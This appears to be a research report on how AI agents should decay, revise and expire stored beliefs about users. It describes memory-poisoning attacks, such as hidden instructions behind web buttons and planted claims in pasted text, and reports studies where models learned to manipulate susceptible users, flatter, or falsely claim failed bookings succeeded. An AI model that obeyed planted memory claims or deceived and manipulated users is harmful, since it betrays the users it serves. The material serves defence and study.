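It is unclear how much an agent should revise its beliefs about a user after a life event. A promotion might make one person want quick answers and another want someone to think aloud with. Only 17.5% of the events in the survey shifted several preferences at once, so an agent that dropped all related preferences after every event would usually be wrong. Lowering its confidence and perhaps asking the user would be better, but a test with five fixed replies can't reward that. This ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain why the models favoured old values, though, because they did so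 even on preferences that the user had expressed in the two weeks before the question.

A December 2026 paper apparently found a much wider gap between models and people. This account of it comes from Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a summary written by a language model and so a weaker source than the paper itself. The paper tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were almost always right when the user stated a change outright, but scored between 2.2% and 13.3% when an event implied it. People scored 93.3% on the implied changes. Some models worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but were no more likely to act on it.

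The most useful finding in Barlark's account is that accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers framed the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. If that is right, tests of this kind may considerably understate how well assistants revise beliefs in normal use. But the same framing also made the models override, without justification, preferences that users had stated explicitly.

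### Why the old value wins

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied what happens inside a model when it gives an outdated answer. They repeatedly changed the value of one item, such as a meal preference, and asked for the latest value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 were earlier values of the item it was asked about.

The model still represented the current value internally when it answered wrongly. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, and on these wrong answers it gave the current value an average probability of about 85%. The errors came from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its prompt. Several old values together could receive more attention than the single current one. Redirecting attention towards the current value, without further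 training, corrected most of the errors.

Stronger models handle simple updates well. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly when they could reason briefly, while GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of them. Long chains of dependent changes remain difficult. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's failures were runs that reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave them the final state.

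An agent can hide an outdated belief or show it with a label saying it is outdated. Guo and colleagues tested a label of this kind, a sentence in the prompt saying that a value was an earlier choice and no longer current. Moving that sentence closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. A label may therefore be enough for a strong model, but leaving the old record out of the prompt is safer for the small models that often run on phones.

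### Revoking a belief step by step

TEPA, which Zhou and colleagues built for tasks where the right tool changes without warning, determines when to leave a record out. Each record has a key that identifies its subject, a value, counts of supporting and conflicting observations, and a status. For Ines, the key could be "commute" and the value "bicycle".

1. When new evidence arrives, the system extracts its key and value.
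2. It compares them with the active records under the same key. A matching value adds one to a record's support count, and a different value adds one to its conflict count.
3. It estimates how likely the record is to be valid as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of supporting observations and f the number of conflicting ones.
4. It revokes the record if that estimate is below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also revokes the record if, with at least three outcomes available, the recent success rate is below 0.34.
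5. A new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations, and the system activates it if its own estimate is at least 0.6.

Revoked records go into an archive, where they can no longer reach the prompt.

The agent drops a well-supported belief mainly because its recent success rate falls. If ten observations supported the bicycle, the estimate in step 3 would need 25 conflicting ones to fall below 0.3. If the recent record covers three outcomes, two conflicts among them are enough for the agent to drop the belief. The train would need three observations to become the active value, so the agent would briefly have no belief about the commute, which is reasonable when the evidence is changing.

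Zhou and colleagues compared TEPA with memories that revoke nothing. After the full reversal, TEPA had a success rate of 0.950, while a memory that only adds records did worse than no memory (0.210 against 0.309). The results were almost the same when the tasks ran on real files. A memory that always overwrites an old value with the latest one also scored 0.210, because it recorded only successes and so kept no record of the outdated value's repeated failures.

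Their condition for a memory to be worse than none is ξη > b, where ξ is the chance of retrieving a stale record, η is the chance of following it and b is the benefit of the rest of the memory. If a stale record appears in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the rest of the memory has to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points to be worth keeping. Revoking a record reduces its ξ to zero, while a warning label can only reduce η.

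TEPA's thresholds suit noisy evidence, such as a tool that sometimes fails by chance, and waiting for repetition gives some protection against contradictions that other people have planted. But when Ines says plainly that she takes the train now, she shouldn't have to say it three times. On a benchmark of plainly stated facts, TEPA did no better than keeping the latest value. An agent could therefore reasonably replace a belief at once when the user corrects it, and wait for repetition when it is inferring from behaviour.

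The experiments also left out the hardest step, which is assigning keys to what people say in real conversation. Fixed rules supplied the keys, and simple programs carried out the drift tasks in place of a language model. Such a system would file a user's broken leg under "health", where it would not conflict with any existing entry.

### Finding the other beliefs that a change affects

CUPMem tries to solve this when it stores new evidence. It files every belief under an area of the user's life and a narrower slot within it. When a conversation indicates a change, the system checks the relevant slot, other areas the change could affect, and a few other records from the whole memory. A language model then decides whether each belief it finds should stay active, become history, be replaced by a new value, or be marked unknown. The model answers later questions only from beliefs that have passed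 this check, so an outdated belief, such as an old commute, can't enter the prompt just because it resembles the question.

Doing this work early has a drawback. CUPMem got only 32% and 43% on the ordinary requests, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the whole history. Some of the difference is probably because CUPMem ran on GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, but it is also easier to block a false belief than to plan around a true one.

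A broken leg also fits awkwardly into CUPMem's four verdicts. Ines will probably cycle again once her leg heals, so her habit isn't over. "Unknown" comes closest, but it doesn't include a time to check again. The agent would do better to store the injury as a separate belief with its own expected end, perhaps three months away, and keep the cycling belief on hold until then. After that it could ask her whether she is riding again, since some people don't return to cycling after an injury.

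*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user, each with its evidence, the situations it covers and a status, and gives the agent only those that could change what it does next. For example, the belief that a user likes gardening matters when she asks for a weekend activity but not when she asks for a train ticket, even if the agent is equally sure of it both times. In theory, the best memory minimises the agent's expected loss, given what it believes about the user. The system doesn't calculate any probabilities, however. A trained model reads the history and the request and writes out the relevant beliefs.

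The status field records whether a preference was superseded or retracted, a distinction that deletion would lose. A superseded preference has been replaced by a newer one, while a retracted preference may still be true, but the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. If Ines asked her agent not to mention her low mood again, the belief would be retracted, and the agent should not silently restore it on evidence that she was feeling low.

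Lu and colleagues report that their system had the best results of the memory systems they compared on two benchmarks, one for answering questions and one for completing tasks with tools. The gain on questions came from selecting beliefs to suit the request. The system rewrites the memory from the original history whenever the history or the request changes, so an error in one version doesn't carry over into the next. But on the question benchmark, when a history is too long for the model to read, the system keeps the beginning and drops the most recent part, where a change of mind is most likely to be. Its records also don't include the date a belief was last supported, so a belief that nothing in the history contradicts stays active no matter how old it is.

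### What should restart the clock

A refresh restarts a belief's decay, so what counts as a refresh matters as much as the half-life. Many of the forgetting-curve systems count retrieval as a refresh, even though retrieving a belief is not evidence that it is true.

Counting the user's acceptance as support can keep an agent confident in a wrong belief, even though it seems safer because the user is involved. Suppose Ines used to prefer morning meetings but has preferred afternoons since changing jobs. Her agent, whose confidence in the old preference has decayed to 0.6, proposes a 9:30 slot for each of her next ten meetings. She accepts eight because she is busy and 9:30 is good enough.

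If the agent uses TEPA's formula and counts each acceptance as support and each refusal as conflict, its confidence is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The belief now looks stronger than before and has a more recent date, but the count measures how often Ines goes along with the agent.

To update its belief correctly, the agent has to compare how likely each reply would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Suppose she would accept 95% of morning slots if she preferred them and 80% if she didn't. An acceptance is then only 1.19 times as likely if she prefers mornings, while a refusal is four times as likely if she doesn't. The eight acceptances multiply the odds that she prefers mornings by about 4, and the two refusals divide them by 16, so the agent's confidence should fall from 0.6 to 0.27.

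The agent could have learned more by offering Ines a choice between 9:30 and 3:00. If she would pick 9:30 nine times in ten when she prefers mornings, and twice in ten when she doesn't, a single choice of 3:00 lowers the agent's confidence that she prefers mornings from 0.6 to 0.16. This is a bigger change than ten replies to a fixed proposal produced, and it takes her no extra effort.

An agent's own words can also reinforce its belief about a user. The agent writes "I've booked 9:30, since you prefer mornings", and the software that extracts memories from the conversation stores the sentence as if Ines had said it. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found a related effect in models that answer a series of questions about a video. When a new clue contradicted an answer they had already given, four frontier models repeated the refuted answer 14.7% to 29.4% of the time, and 14 open models did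 so 29.0% to 65.0% of the time. Telling one open model to ignore its earlier answers didn't help. For three models, removing those answers from the conversation worked about as well as having the user point out the errors. The same remedy is easy to apply to memory software, which can leave the agent's replies out of what it counts as evidence, though questions about a video are very different from beliefs about a person.

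| Event | Value as evidence | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| The software retrieves the belief | None | No change, though the record may stay easy to find |
| The agent repeats the belief in a reply | None | No change |
| The user accepts a suggestion based on it | Weak | Small adjustment to confidence, no restart |
| The user chooses it from real alternatives | Strong | Restart |
| The user mentions it as current, unprompted | Strong | Restart |
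| The user mentions it as past ("when I used to cycle") | Strong, against the belief | End the belief |

These rules follow from how evidence works, but nobody has yet compared them on real users over several months. The last row also requires a model that can distinguish past from present tense, because a system that only matched topics would count "when I used to cycle" as evidence that the user still cycles.

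Support should also be independent. Five requests for short answers in one hurried evening should count as a single refresh.

### How the clock and the evidence combine

Decay and new evidence work best as two steps of the same calculation. The schedule sets the agent's confidence in a belief just before a message arrives, and the message then raises or lowers that confidence.

Without decay, an agent needs too much evidence before it changes its mind about something it learned long ago. Suppose that in December Ines mentions reading on the train that morning. Someone who cycles to work might take the train once, but say the remark is ten times as likely from someone who has stopped cycling. If the agent's confidence that Ines cycles to work were still 0.95, the remark would lower it to 0.66, and the agent would keep planning bicycle rides. If decay had already reduced that confidence to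 0.6, the remark would lower it to 0.13.

Silence can also be evidence, depending on how often the agent would expect the user to mention the subject. Suppose Ines mentioned her cycling about once every two months until June. If she still cycled, two months of silence would be quite likely (a 37% chance), but six months would be unlikely (5%). Ignoring ordinary decay, and assuming that if she stopped, she did so soon after June, the agent's confidence that she still cycles should fall from 0.95 to about 0.88 by the end of August and 0.49 by the end of December. If a user mentions an allergy only about once a year, eight months of silence should lower the agent's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.98. This reasoning works only if the user has kept using the agent for the kinds of request in which the subject used to come up.

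Sometimes, though, the agent gets no sign of a change, not even an unusual silence. Ines mentioned her low mood during ten days in March and might never have mentioned it again, whether or not it lifted. A system that waits for a contradiction would then never drop the belief that her mood is low, so the agent can only rely on how long such moods usually last.

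## Manipulation of stored beliefs and of the user

Decay makes an old belief easier to overturn. That helps the agent when Ines mentions reading on the train, but it also helps anyone who wants to change what the agent believes about her. The agent reads web pages, e-mails and shared files for her, and the software that extracts memories may store a stranger's claim about her. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Accurate memories carry a different risk, because the agent or the company that runs it can use them to steer her.

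### Beliefs that outsiders plant

Companies already plant beliefs in assistants to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that dozens of companies were hiding instructions behind buttons on web pages, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*. Clicking one can leave an instruction in the assistant's memory that skews its later recommendations. If Ines clicked such a button on a page about rail passes, her agent might favour one ticket seller for months.

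A planted memory can affect every later conversation on the same subject, whereas a misleading page usually affects only one answer. Retrieval ranks memories by their similarity to the request, not by their trustworthiness, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, so a planted claim can rank as high as a genuine one. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites one attack that worked at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, and another that worked 76.8% of the time through ordinary queries alone.

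In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identified four channels through which content enters an agent's memory and six classes of attack that use them. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, so making an assistant more attentive may also make it more vulnerable. Existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) did not cover these attacks.

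A developer can check a claim before the agent stores it, when the software retrieves it, or just before the agent acts on it. At every stage, wording is a poor guide to whether the claim can be trusted. In the experiments of *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, a system that judged claims by content gave high trust to a planted claim that sounded confident. The paper's remedy is to give each memory the lower of its content score and its source score, and to apply the source score to anything the agent derives from that memory. A claim that scores 0.9 for content but comes from a web page with a score of 0.2 gets 0.2, and repeating the claim in a summary can't raise that score.

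### A change of mind or a planted claim

Source labels fail when the user herself passes on someone else's claim. If Ines pasted a paragraph from another person's document into the chat, the software would label the paragraph as hers.

Hossain and colleagues designed CAPTURE, published in September 2026, for cases like this. In their example, an agent has recorded that a user wants detailed technical explanations, but in the sixth week it encounters a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries with no code. The same wording could have any of four explanations. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. An outsider may also have planted the sentence in a file, hoping that the agent will start pasting in unreviewed code.

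Many systems decide such cases from two facts, the time since the old belief was last supported (recency) and the channel through which the new claim arrived (source). Hossain and colleagues proved that for any rule limited to those two facts, a capable attacker can ensure that

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how much planted claims differ from genuine ones in recency and source when the attacker imitates genuine claims as closely as possible. It is 0 if both kinds have the same mix of recency and source, and 1 if they never overlap. When δ is 0, a rule's two error rates add up to 1 whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. The bound applies to any decay schedule that lets a new claim replace an old belief simply because the old belief has aged enough.

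On 480 matched pairs of planted and genuine claims, the measured difference was about 0.34, so the share of planted claims accepted and the share of genuine claims rejected had to add up to at least 0.66. A filter that accepts updates only from the user's own channel accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones, almost exactly that minimum. A separate classifier that read the whole interaction history reduced the total to about 0.33 on pairs it had not seen. The history shows, for instance, whether the user had recently revised the same belief and whether anything since had supported the revision. These figures describe one simulated attacker, and a better imitator could do more damage.

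The bound no longer applies if the agent asks the user, because her answer is new information. Asking is worthwhile when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the error rate of the best guess. The proof assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the answer, and that a wrong answer is equally likely whether the claim is planted or genuine. Real users may click "yes" without reading, which would make the agent more likely to accept planted claims.

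### Three decay rates and a quarantine

In CAPTURE, a trained network called the gate compares each new claim with the history and chooses whether to keep the old belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. CAPTURE limits questions to about one in twelve interactions. Replacing a lasting belief takes two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session, so a single planted sentence can't replace one.

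Each belief then goes into one of three layers. Its confidence is its original value multiplied by e^(−γt) and by a factor between 0 and 1 from the gate, where t is the number of days since the belief was last supported and γ is the layer's daily decay rate. The table shows the effect of γ alone.

| Where the claim sits | Daily rate | Half-life | Left after 14 days | Left after 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
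| Stable layer, such as a profession | 0.01 | 69 days | 87% | 9% |
| Contextual layer, such as a preference for one project | 0.1 | 7 days | 25% | Practically nothing |
| Transient layer, such as a goal for one session | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.1% | Practically nothing |
| Quarantine | 0.135 | 5 days | 15%, then removal | None |

The system does not use quarantined claims in its answers. If new evidence supports a claim within 14 days, the system moves it into the appropriate layer. Otherwise, it drops the claim.

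Even the slowest rate is fast for a lasting fact about a person. By December, the agent's confidence in Ines's nut allergy would have fallen to about 9% of its starting value. The software might still find the record, because confidence counts for only a fifth of the retrieval score, but the confidence value would no longer be a useful guide to whether she is allergic.

Hossain and colleagues picked the three rates by trying a few values on simulated conversations. For the stable layer they preferred 0.01 a day, a half-life of 69 days, to 0.003, a half-life of 231 days. Events in those conversations were typically eight hours apart and at most 14 days apart, so the tests could hardly show what a 69-day half-life does to a fact that goes unmentioned for most of a year. When they let the system learn the rates, all three drifted towards 0.08 a day, a half-life of about nine days, and the share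 of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.1 percentage points.

### What CAPTURE gained

The main test used 480 simulated episodes from 96 users. An attack counted as successful only if the planted claim changed an answer. The adaptive attacker in the last column had CAPTURE's published weights and searched for wordings the gate was likely to accept.

| Memory system | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks wrongly stored | Successful attacks | Successful attacks, adaptive attacker |
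|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% | Not tested |
| Newest claim replaces the old one, with history kept | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Source filter | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Network with the same training labels, without layers | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

Against the ordinary attacker, CAPTURE scored 2.2 points lower on adaptation than recency-based memory but cut successful attacks by more than three quarters. Against the adaptive attacker, it did no better than the source filter, and the difference was within the margin of error. Its remaining advantage there was following more genuine changes. Most of its gain over the simpler systems came from training on labelled examples, since a more conventional network trained on the same labels performed almost as well.

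Half of the successful attacks used text that the user had pasted in. Claims in pasted text succeeded 17.5% of the time against CAPTURE and 43.6% of the time against the source filter. Another 21% of the successful attacks repeated a small shift over many turns, which looks much like a gradual change of taste. Most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed were ones that users had hinted at, as Ines might by asking about rail passes.

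Whether CAPTURE's trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often real users face these attacks, which the simulated data cannot show. If one contradicting claim in 1,000 is planted, then out of 100,000 such claims, CAPTURE would stop about 40 more attacks than recency-based memory but miss about 2,200 more genuine changes, or 55 for each additional attack stopped. That is worthwhile if the attack would empty a bank account, but not if it would promote a ticket seller. The case for CAPTURE is stronger when harmless remarks such as jokes and typos are also counted, because they are far more common than attacks and CAPTURE wrongly stores far fewer of them than recency-based memory does.

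Language models also wrote the episodes, so a system could do well by learning the models' habits. To check this, Hossain and colleagues had twelve outsiders write 240 new attacks, of which 18.3% worked against CAPTURE. They also recorded 40 people using an assistant over two to three weeks and later inserted attacks into copies of the histories. CAPTURE let through 12% of those attacks, compared with 43% for recency-based memory, but the researchers had written the attacks themselves. On Li and colleagues' HorizonBench, which contains no attacks, CAPTURE was about as accurate as recency-based memory at revising beliefs. The evaluation did not follow any real person long enough to test slow decay and an attacker together.

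### Persuasion with true beliefs

An operator can steer Ines without planting beliefs in its agent's memory. A shop's agent could remember that she buys more when tired and time its offers accordingly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation in terms of an incentive to change the person, intent, covertness and harm. By that standard, an agent that openly suggests a train-friendly lunch is helpful, while one that uses its record of an old low mood to sell her a holiday, without telling her why it chose that moment, comes much closer to manipulation.

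*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data strengthens AI persuasion. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than those who debated a person without it.

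That figure combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of debating a machine. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The paper originally called this difference significant, but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* reported a calculation error and raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

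A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation made models slightly more persuasive. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Prompting the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

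Newer trials also suggest that AI persuades mainly through information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. An agent could therefore be highly persuasive without storing anything about the user.

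*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An operator that personalises a message using a stale belief about a user might therefore persuade them less than it would with a generic message.

None of these trials gave the model months of one person's history. A long memory can hold information more useful for persuasion than age and party, such as which arguments worked last time. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory built to persuade the same user in conversations spread over years. It records the user's trust and receptiveness, the strategies that succeeded and the concessions made in past negotiations. The small effects in the political trials are reassuring about short conversations with a basic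 profile, but they are weak evidence about the effects of such a memory.

### When it pays to change the user

A system can also gain by changing what a person wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders rewarded for engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to move users towards those tastes. In simulations, such a recommender pushed users' preferences towards the same point, and one trained only on the next click did so to a lesser degree.

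The proposed remedy is to compare the predicted shift in a user's tastes with "safe" shifts, such as those that would occur under random recommendations, and to penalise the difference. The penalised recommender kept users engaged while avoiding the worst shifts. However, the method needs a good model of how people change, and it discourages some changes that users would welcome.

Good calibration can't reveal this kind of influence. If short answers were the easiest way to earn Ines's approval, and her agent gradually taught her to expect them, its stored belief "likes terse answers" would be true, recent and well supported.

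Developers can remove the incentive to manipulate users by not rewarding the agent for the effects of its own influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests scoring content by the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that the agent gains no reward by changing them. But the original model becomes outdated, and updating it with the user's current opinions makes the score depend on the agent's influence again. Developers can reduce this conflict by using current beliefs to answer the user but not to calculate the reward that trains the agent.

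Holding on to a user's original preferences doesn't always prevent manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. If it counts Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him produces a net gain from the third step. If it uses his initial preferences instead, and he starts out as a believer, it will try to keep him one. Regular retraining may not help, because Bob will confirm that he wants more of the same.

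Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign of manipulation, but it has no reason to avoid clickbait that loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system so cautious that it often did nothing.

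### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a chatbot can learn to harm users selectively, based on descriptions of them. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the trained model encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice. It distinguished them by background information that described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent. The effect persisted when the descriptions left out gullibility.

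Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users, because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm. Filtering out bad conversations helped more, but in a booking task it led the model to try to talk the user out of the trip instead of falsely claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

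The researchers simulated the users and chose what those users would reward, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often it happens. Williams and colleagues point to a parallel study with real people, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their evaluators. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. Neither case involved a model that singled out susceptible people, but an agent with a long memory would have many more cues for identifying them than a short background description provides.

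### Does decay protect the user?

Expiry leaves less in the profile for a persuader to use. But most of the six facts in Salvi and colleagues' debates stay true for years, so an accurate schedule would keep them. It would delete the record of Ines's low mood within weeks, so no one could exploit it in the summer, but it wouldn't protect her during the ten days in March when she was most vulnerable. Mismatched appeals do worse than generic ones, so removing stale beliefs could make the rest of the profile more useful to a persuader.

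Decay also clears planted beliefs, though slowly. If an agent holds one with 0.9 confidence, the base rate is close to zero and the half-life is 180 days, confidence takes about five months to fall below 0.5. A half-life of a week would cut that to six days, but the outsider could plant the claim again, and the agent would also lose much of what Ines really said.

Trusting memory entries less as they age can favour the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) uses such a rule alongside other checks, on the grounds that old information is more likely to be obsolete or corrupted. But a planted claim can do damage while it is new, when the rule assigns it more trust than anything the user said months earlier.

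Forgetting the least useful entries works no better. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted instructions succeeded about 80% of the time against a memory that kept the entries it scored as most useful, the same rate as against a memory that kept everything, because the planted entries scored well. Adding a check on each entry's source reduced the rate to zero in that test, although forged sources weakened the protection. Source information also mattered in CAPTURE, where removing source labels raised successful attacks by 14 points and removing the gate raised them by 22, compared with 3.3 for removing the separate layers.

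Expiry works better on claims that the agent hasn't accepted yet. In CAPTURE, 58% of the blocked attacks ended in quarantine, where no support for the claim appeared. Dropping an unsupported claim after 14 days does the user little harm, since she can repeat it if it came from her.

Decay of accepted beliefs gives more weight to whoever spoke last. Suppose Ines told her agent in January to check with her before every payment, and the agent now reads a sentence in a document saying that she no longer wants this. The agent gives the sentence little weight, treating it as only twice as likely to appear if she has changed her mind as if she hasn't. If the agent's confidence in the old belief is still 0.95, the sentence lowers it to 0.90. If decay has already reduced that confidence to 0.6, the sentence lowers it to 0.43, and an agent with a threshold of 0.5 would start paying without asking.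 Limits that a user has set on an agent's powers should therefore stay in force until she lifts them herself, through a channel that documents can't write to.

Choosing a decay schedule is harder for other protective beliefs. Suppose a user mentions that she lost money to a caller posing as her bank, and her agent infers that she is at risk from such calls. An extra warning would do little harm and a second loss could be ruinous, so, as with the allergy, the agent should act on the belief even at low confidence. A hard expiry date would end the warnings while the danger remained. But a dishonest seller could use the same record to choose whom to pressure, and in Williams and colleagues' experiment this sort of description identified the 2%. No half-life can separate the two uses, so a developer would have to restrict the record to fraud warnings and keep it out of the prompt when the agent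 recommends products.

A schedule that asks users to renew the agent's beliefs about them creates further openings for manipulation. If an agent holds 200 beliefs and each needs renewal every 285 days, it will ask about five questions a week. An operator that profits from a belief could word the question so that "yes" is the easy answer, or attach an offer to it. Users who get used to such questions may also answer a fake one. The agent can limit the pressure on users by offering real alternatives, keeping renewal separate from anything it sells, and letting an ordinary preference lapse when the user ignores the question.

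## The case for and against expiry by default

An agent can be designed to drop an inferred preference when the user ignores a question about it. Several current assistants instead keep an inference until something contradicts it or the user deletes it. Users may never learn which default their assistant uses.

In this report, a belief expires when the agent stops using it even though no evidence has arrived against it. This can happen on a fixed date, or when decay lowers the agent's confidence in the belief below the level at which acting on it is worthwhile.

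### Five possible defaults

The table applies five rules to what Ines's agent believes about her in December. Rules that need a period use five months without fresh support.

| Default | Cycles to work (false) | Likes terse answers (true) | Is in a low mood (false) | Is allergic to nuts (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep until contradicted | Wrongly kept | Kept | Wrongly kept | Kept |
| Expire unless renewed | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Wrongly dropped |
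| Expire inferences, keep statements | Wrongly kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Set expiry by kind of attribute and sensitivity | Dropped or checked | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Let the user choose | Up to her | Up to her | Up to her | Up to her |

Setting expiry by kind looks perfect in the table only on the assumption that the software classifies every belief correctly. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that a fact's content only partly predicts how long it will stay true, so a real system would misclassify some beliefs.

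A product that lets users choose whether inferences about them expire still needs a default for people who never open the menu.

### Arguments for expiry

A user can correct an agent's belief only if they know the agent holds it, and they never see the suggestions that a wrong belief led the agent to leave out. *Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default*, a blog post for developers, proposes giving each new memory a lease. The state of a task would last minutes or hours, observations about a workflow would last days or weeks, and user preferences would last longer, with a review. A memory would become permanent only after repeated confirmation.

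But forgetting also causes errors that nobody notices. If the agent's record of the allergy expires, Ines finds out when she reads the recipe, or after she has eaten the cake. The risk of unnoticed errors is therefore a reason for expiry only for beliefs that do more harm when wrongly kept than when wrongly lost. Under the post's proposal, a belief can also become permanent through "successful reuse without contradiction", which would count the agent's own use of a belief as support for it.

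Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the best-known case for expiry dates in *Delete* (2009). He argued that human forgetting had long allowed people to change and move on from their past, and that digital storage was taking this away. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006 a US border guard looked Feldmar up online, found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and refused him entry. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that software should ask for an expiry date whenever someone saves a piece of information, and delete the information on that date. Users could choose a distant date, and the choice was partly meant to make them consider how long they needed the information.

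This doesn't transfer easily to inferred traits, because Ines never saved "is in a low mood" and nobody could have asked her for an expiry date. In *Forgetting Footprints, Shunning Shadows* (2011), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops distinguished the data footprints that people leave themselves from the data shadow that others create about them. An inferred trait is part of the shadow. Whoever created it would have to pick the expiry date, and the moment of reflection that Mayer-Schönberger wanted would disappear.

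Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell took nearly the opposite view in *Total Recall*, also published in 2009, and recommended recording almost everything about one's own life because a full record would help with health, work and memory. Their position is more persuasive for a private assistant than for the open web. Feldmar's problem was that a stranger read about his past, whereas Ines's agent uses its memory mainly to help Ines.

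Even a private memory can hold someone back. If the agent believes that Ines is a nervous speaker, it may keep suggesting that she send a memo instead, which gives her less practice. But if it forgot that she was trying to become a better speaker, that would also make it harder for her to improve. People's freedom to change is a reason to expire descriptions of what they are like, but a poor reason to expire the goals they have set themselves.

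Expiry protects privacy because nobody can steal or subpoena an inference that has been deleted. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) lists long-term retention of a person's history among the significant privacy concerns raised by agentic AI. It also says that rights such as access and erasure would be very difficult to put into practice. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's council on AI and digital affairs, gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder she shares with her agent but can't easily tell whether the agent's memory still holds the contents. Automatic expiry would eventually clear such remnants without her having to find them.

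It would do so only if expiry meant deletion and the agent could not infer the belief again from old chats. Expiry also comes too late to protect Ines while her low mood lasts. For sensitive matters, limiting what the agent may infer or store protects users more than limiting how long it keeps the result.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a rule of the first kind in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It applies when a company bases important decisions on high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. Before drawing such an inference, the company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

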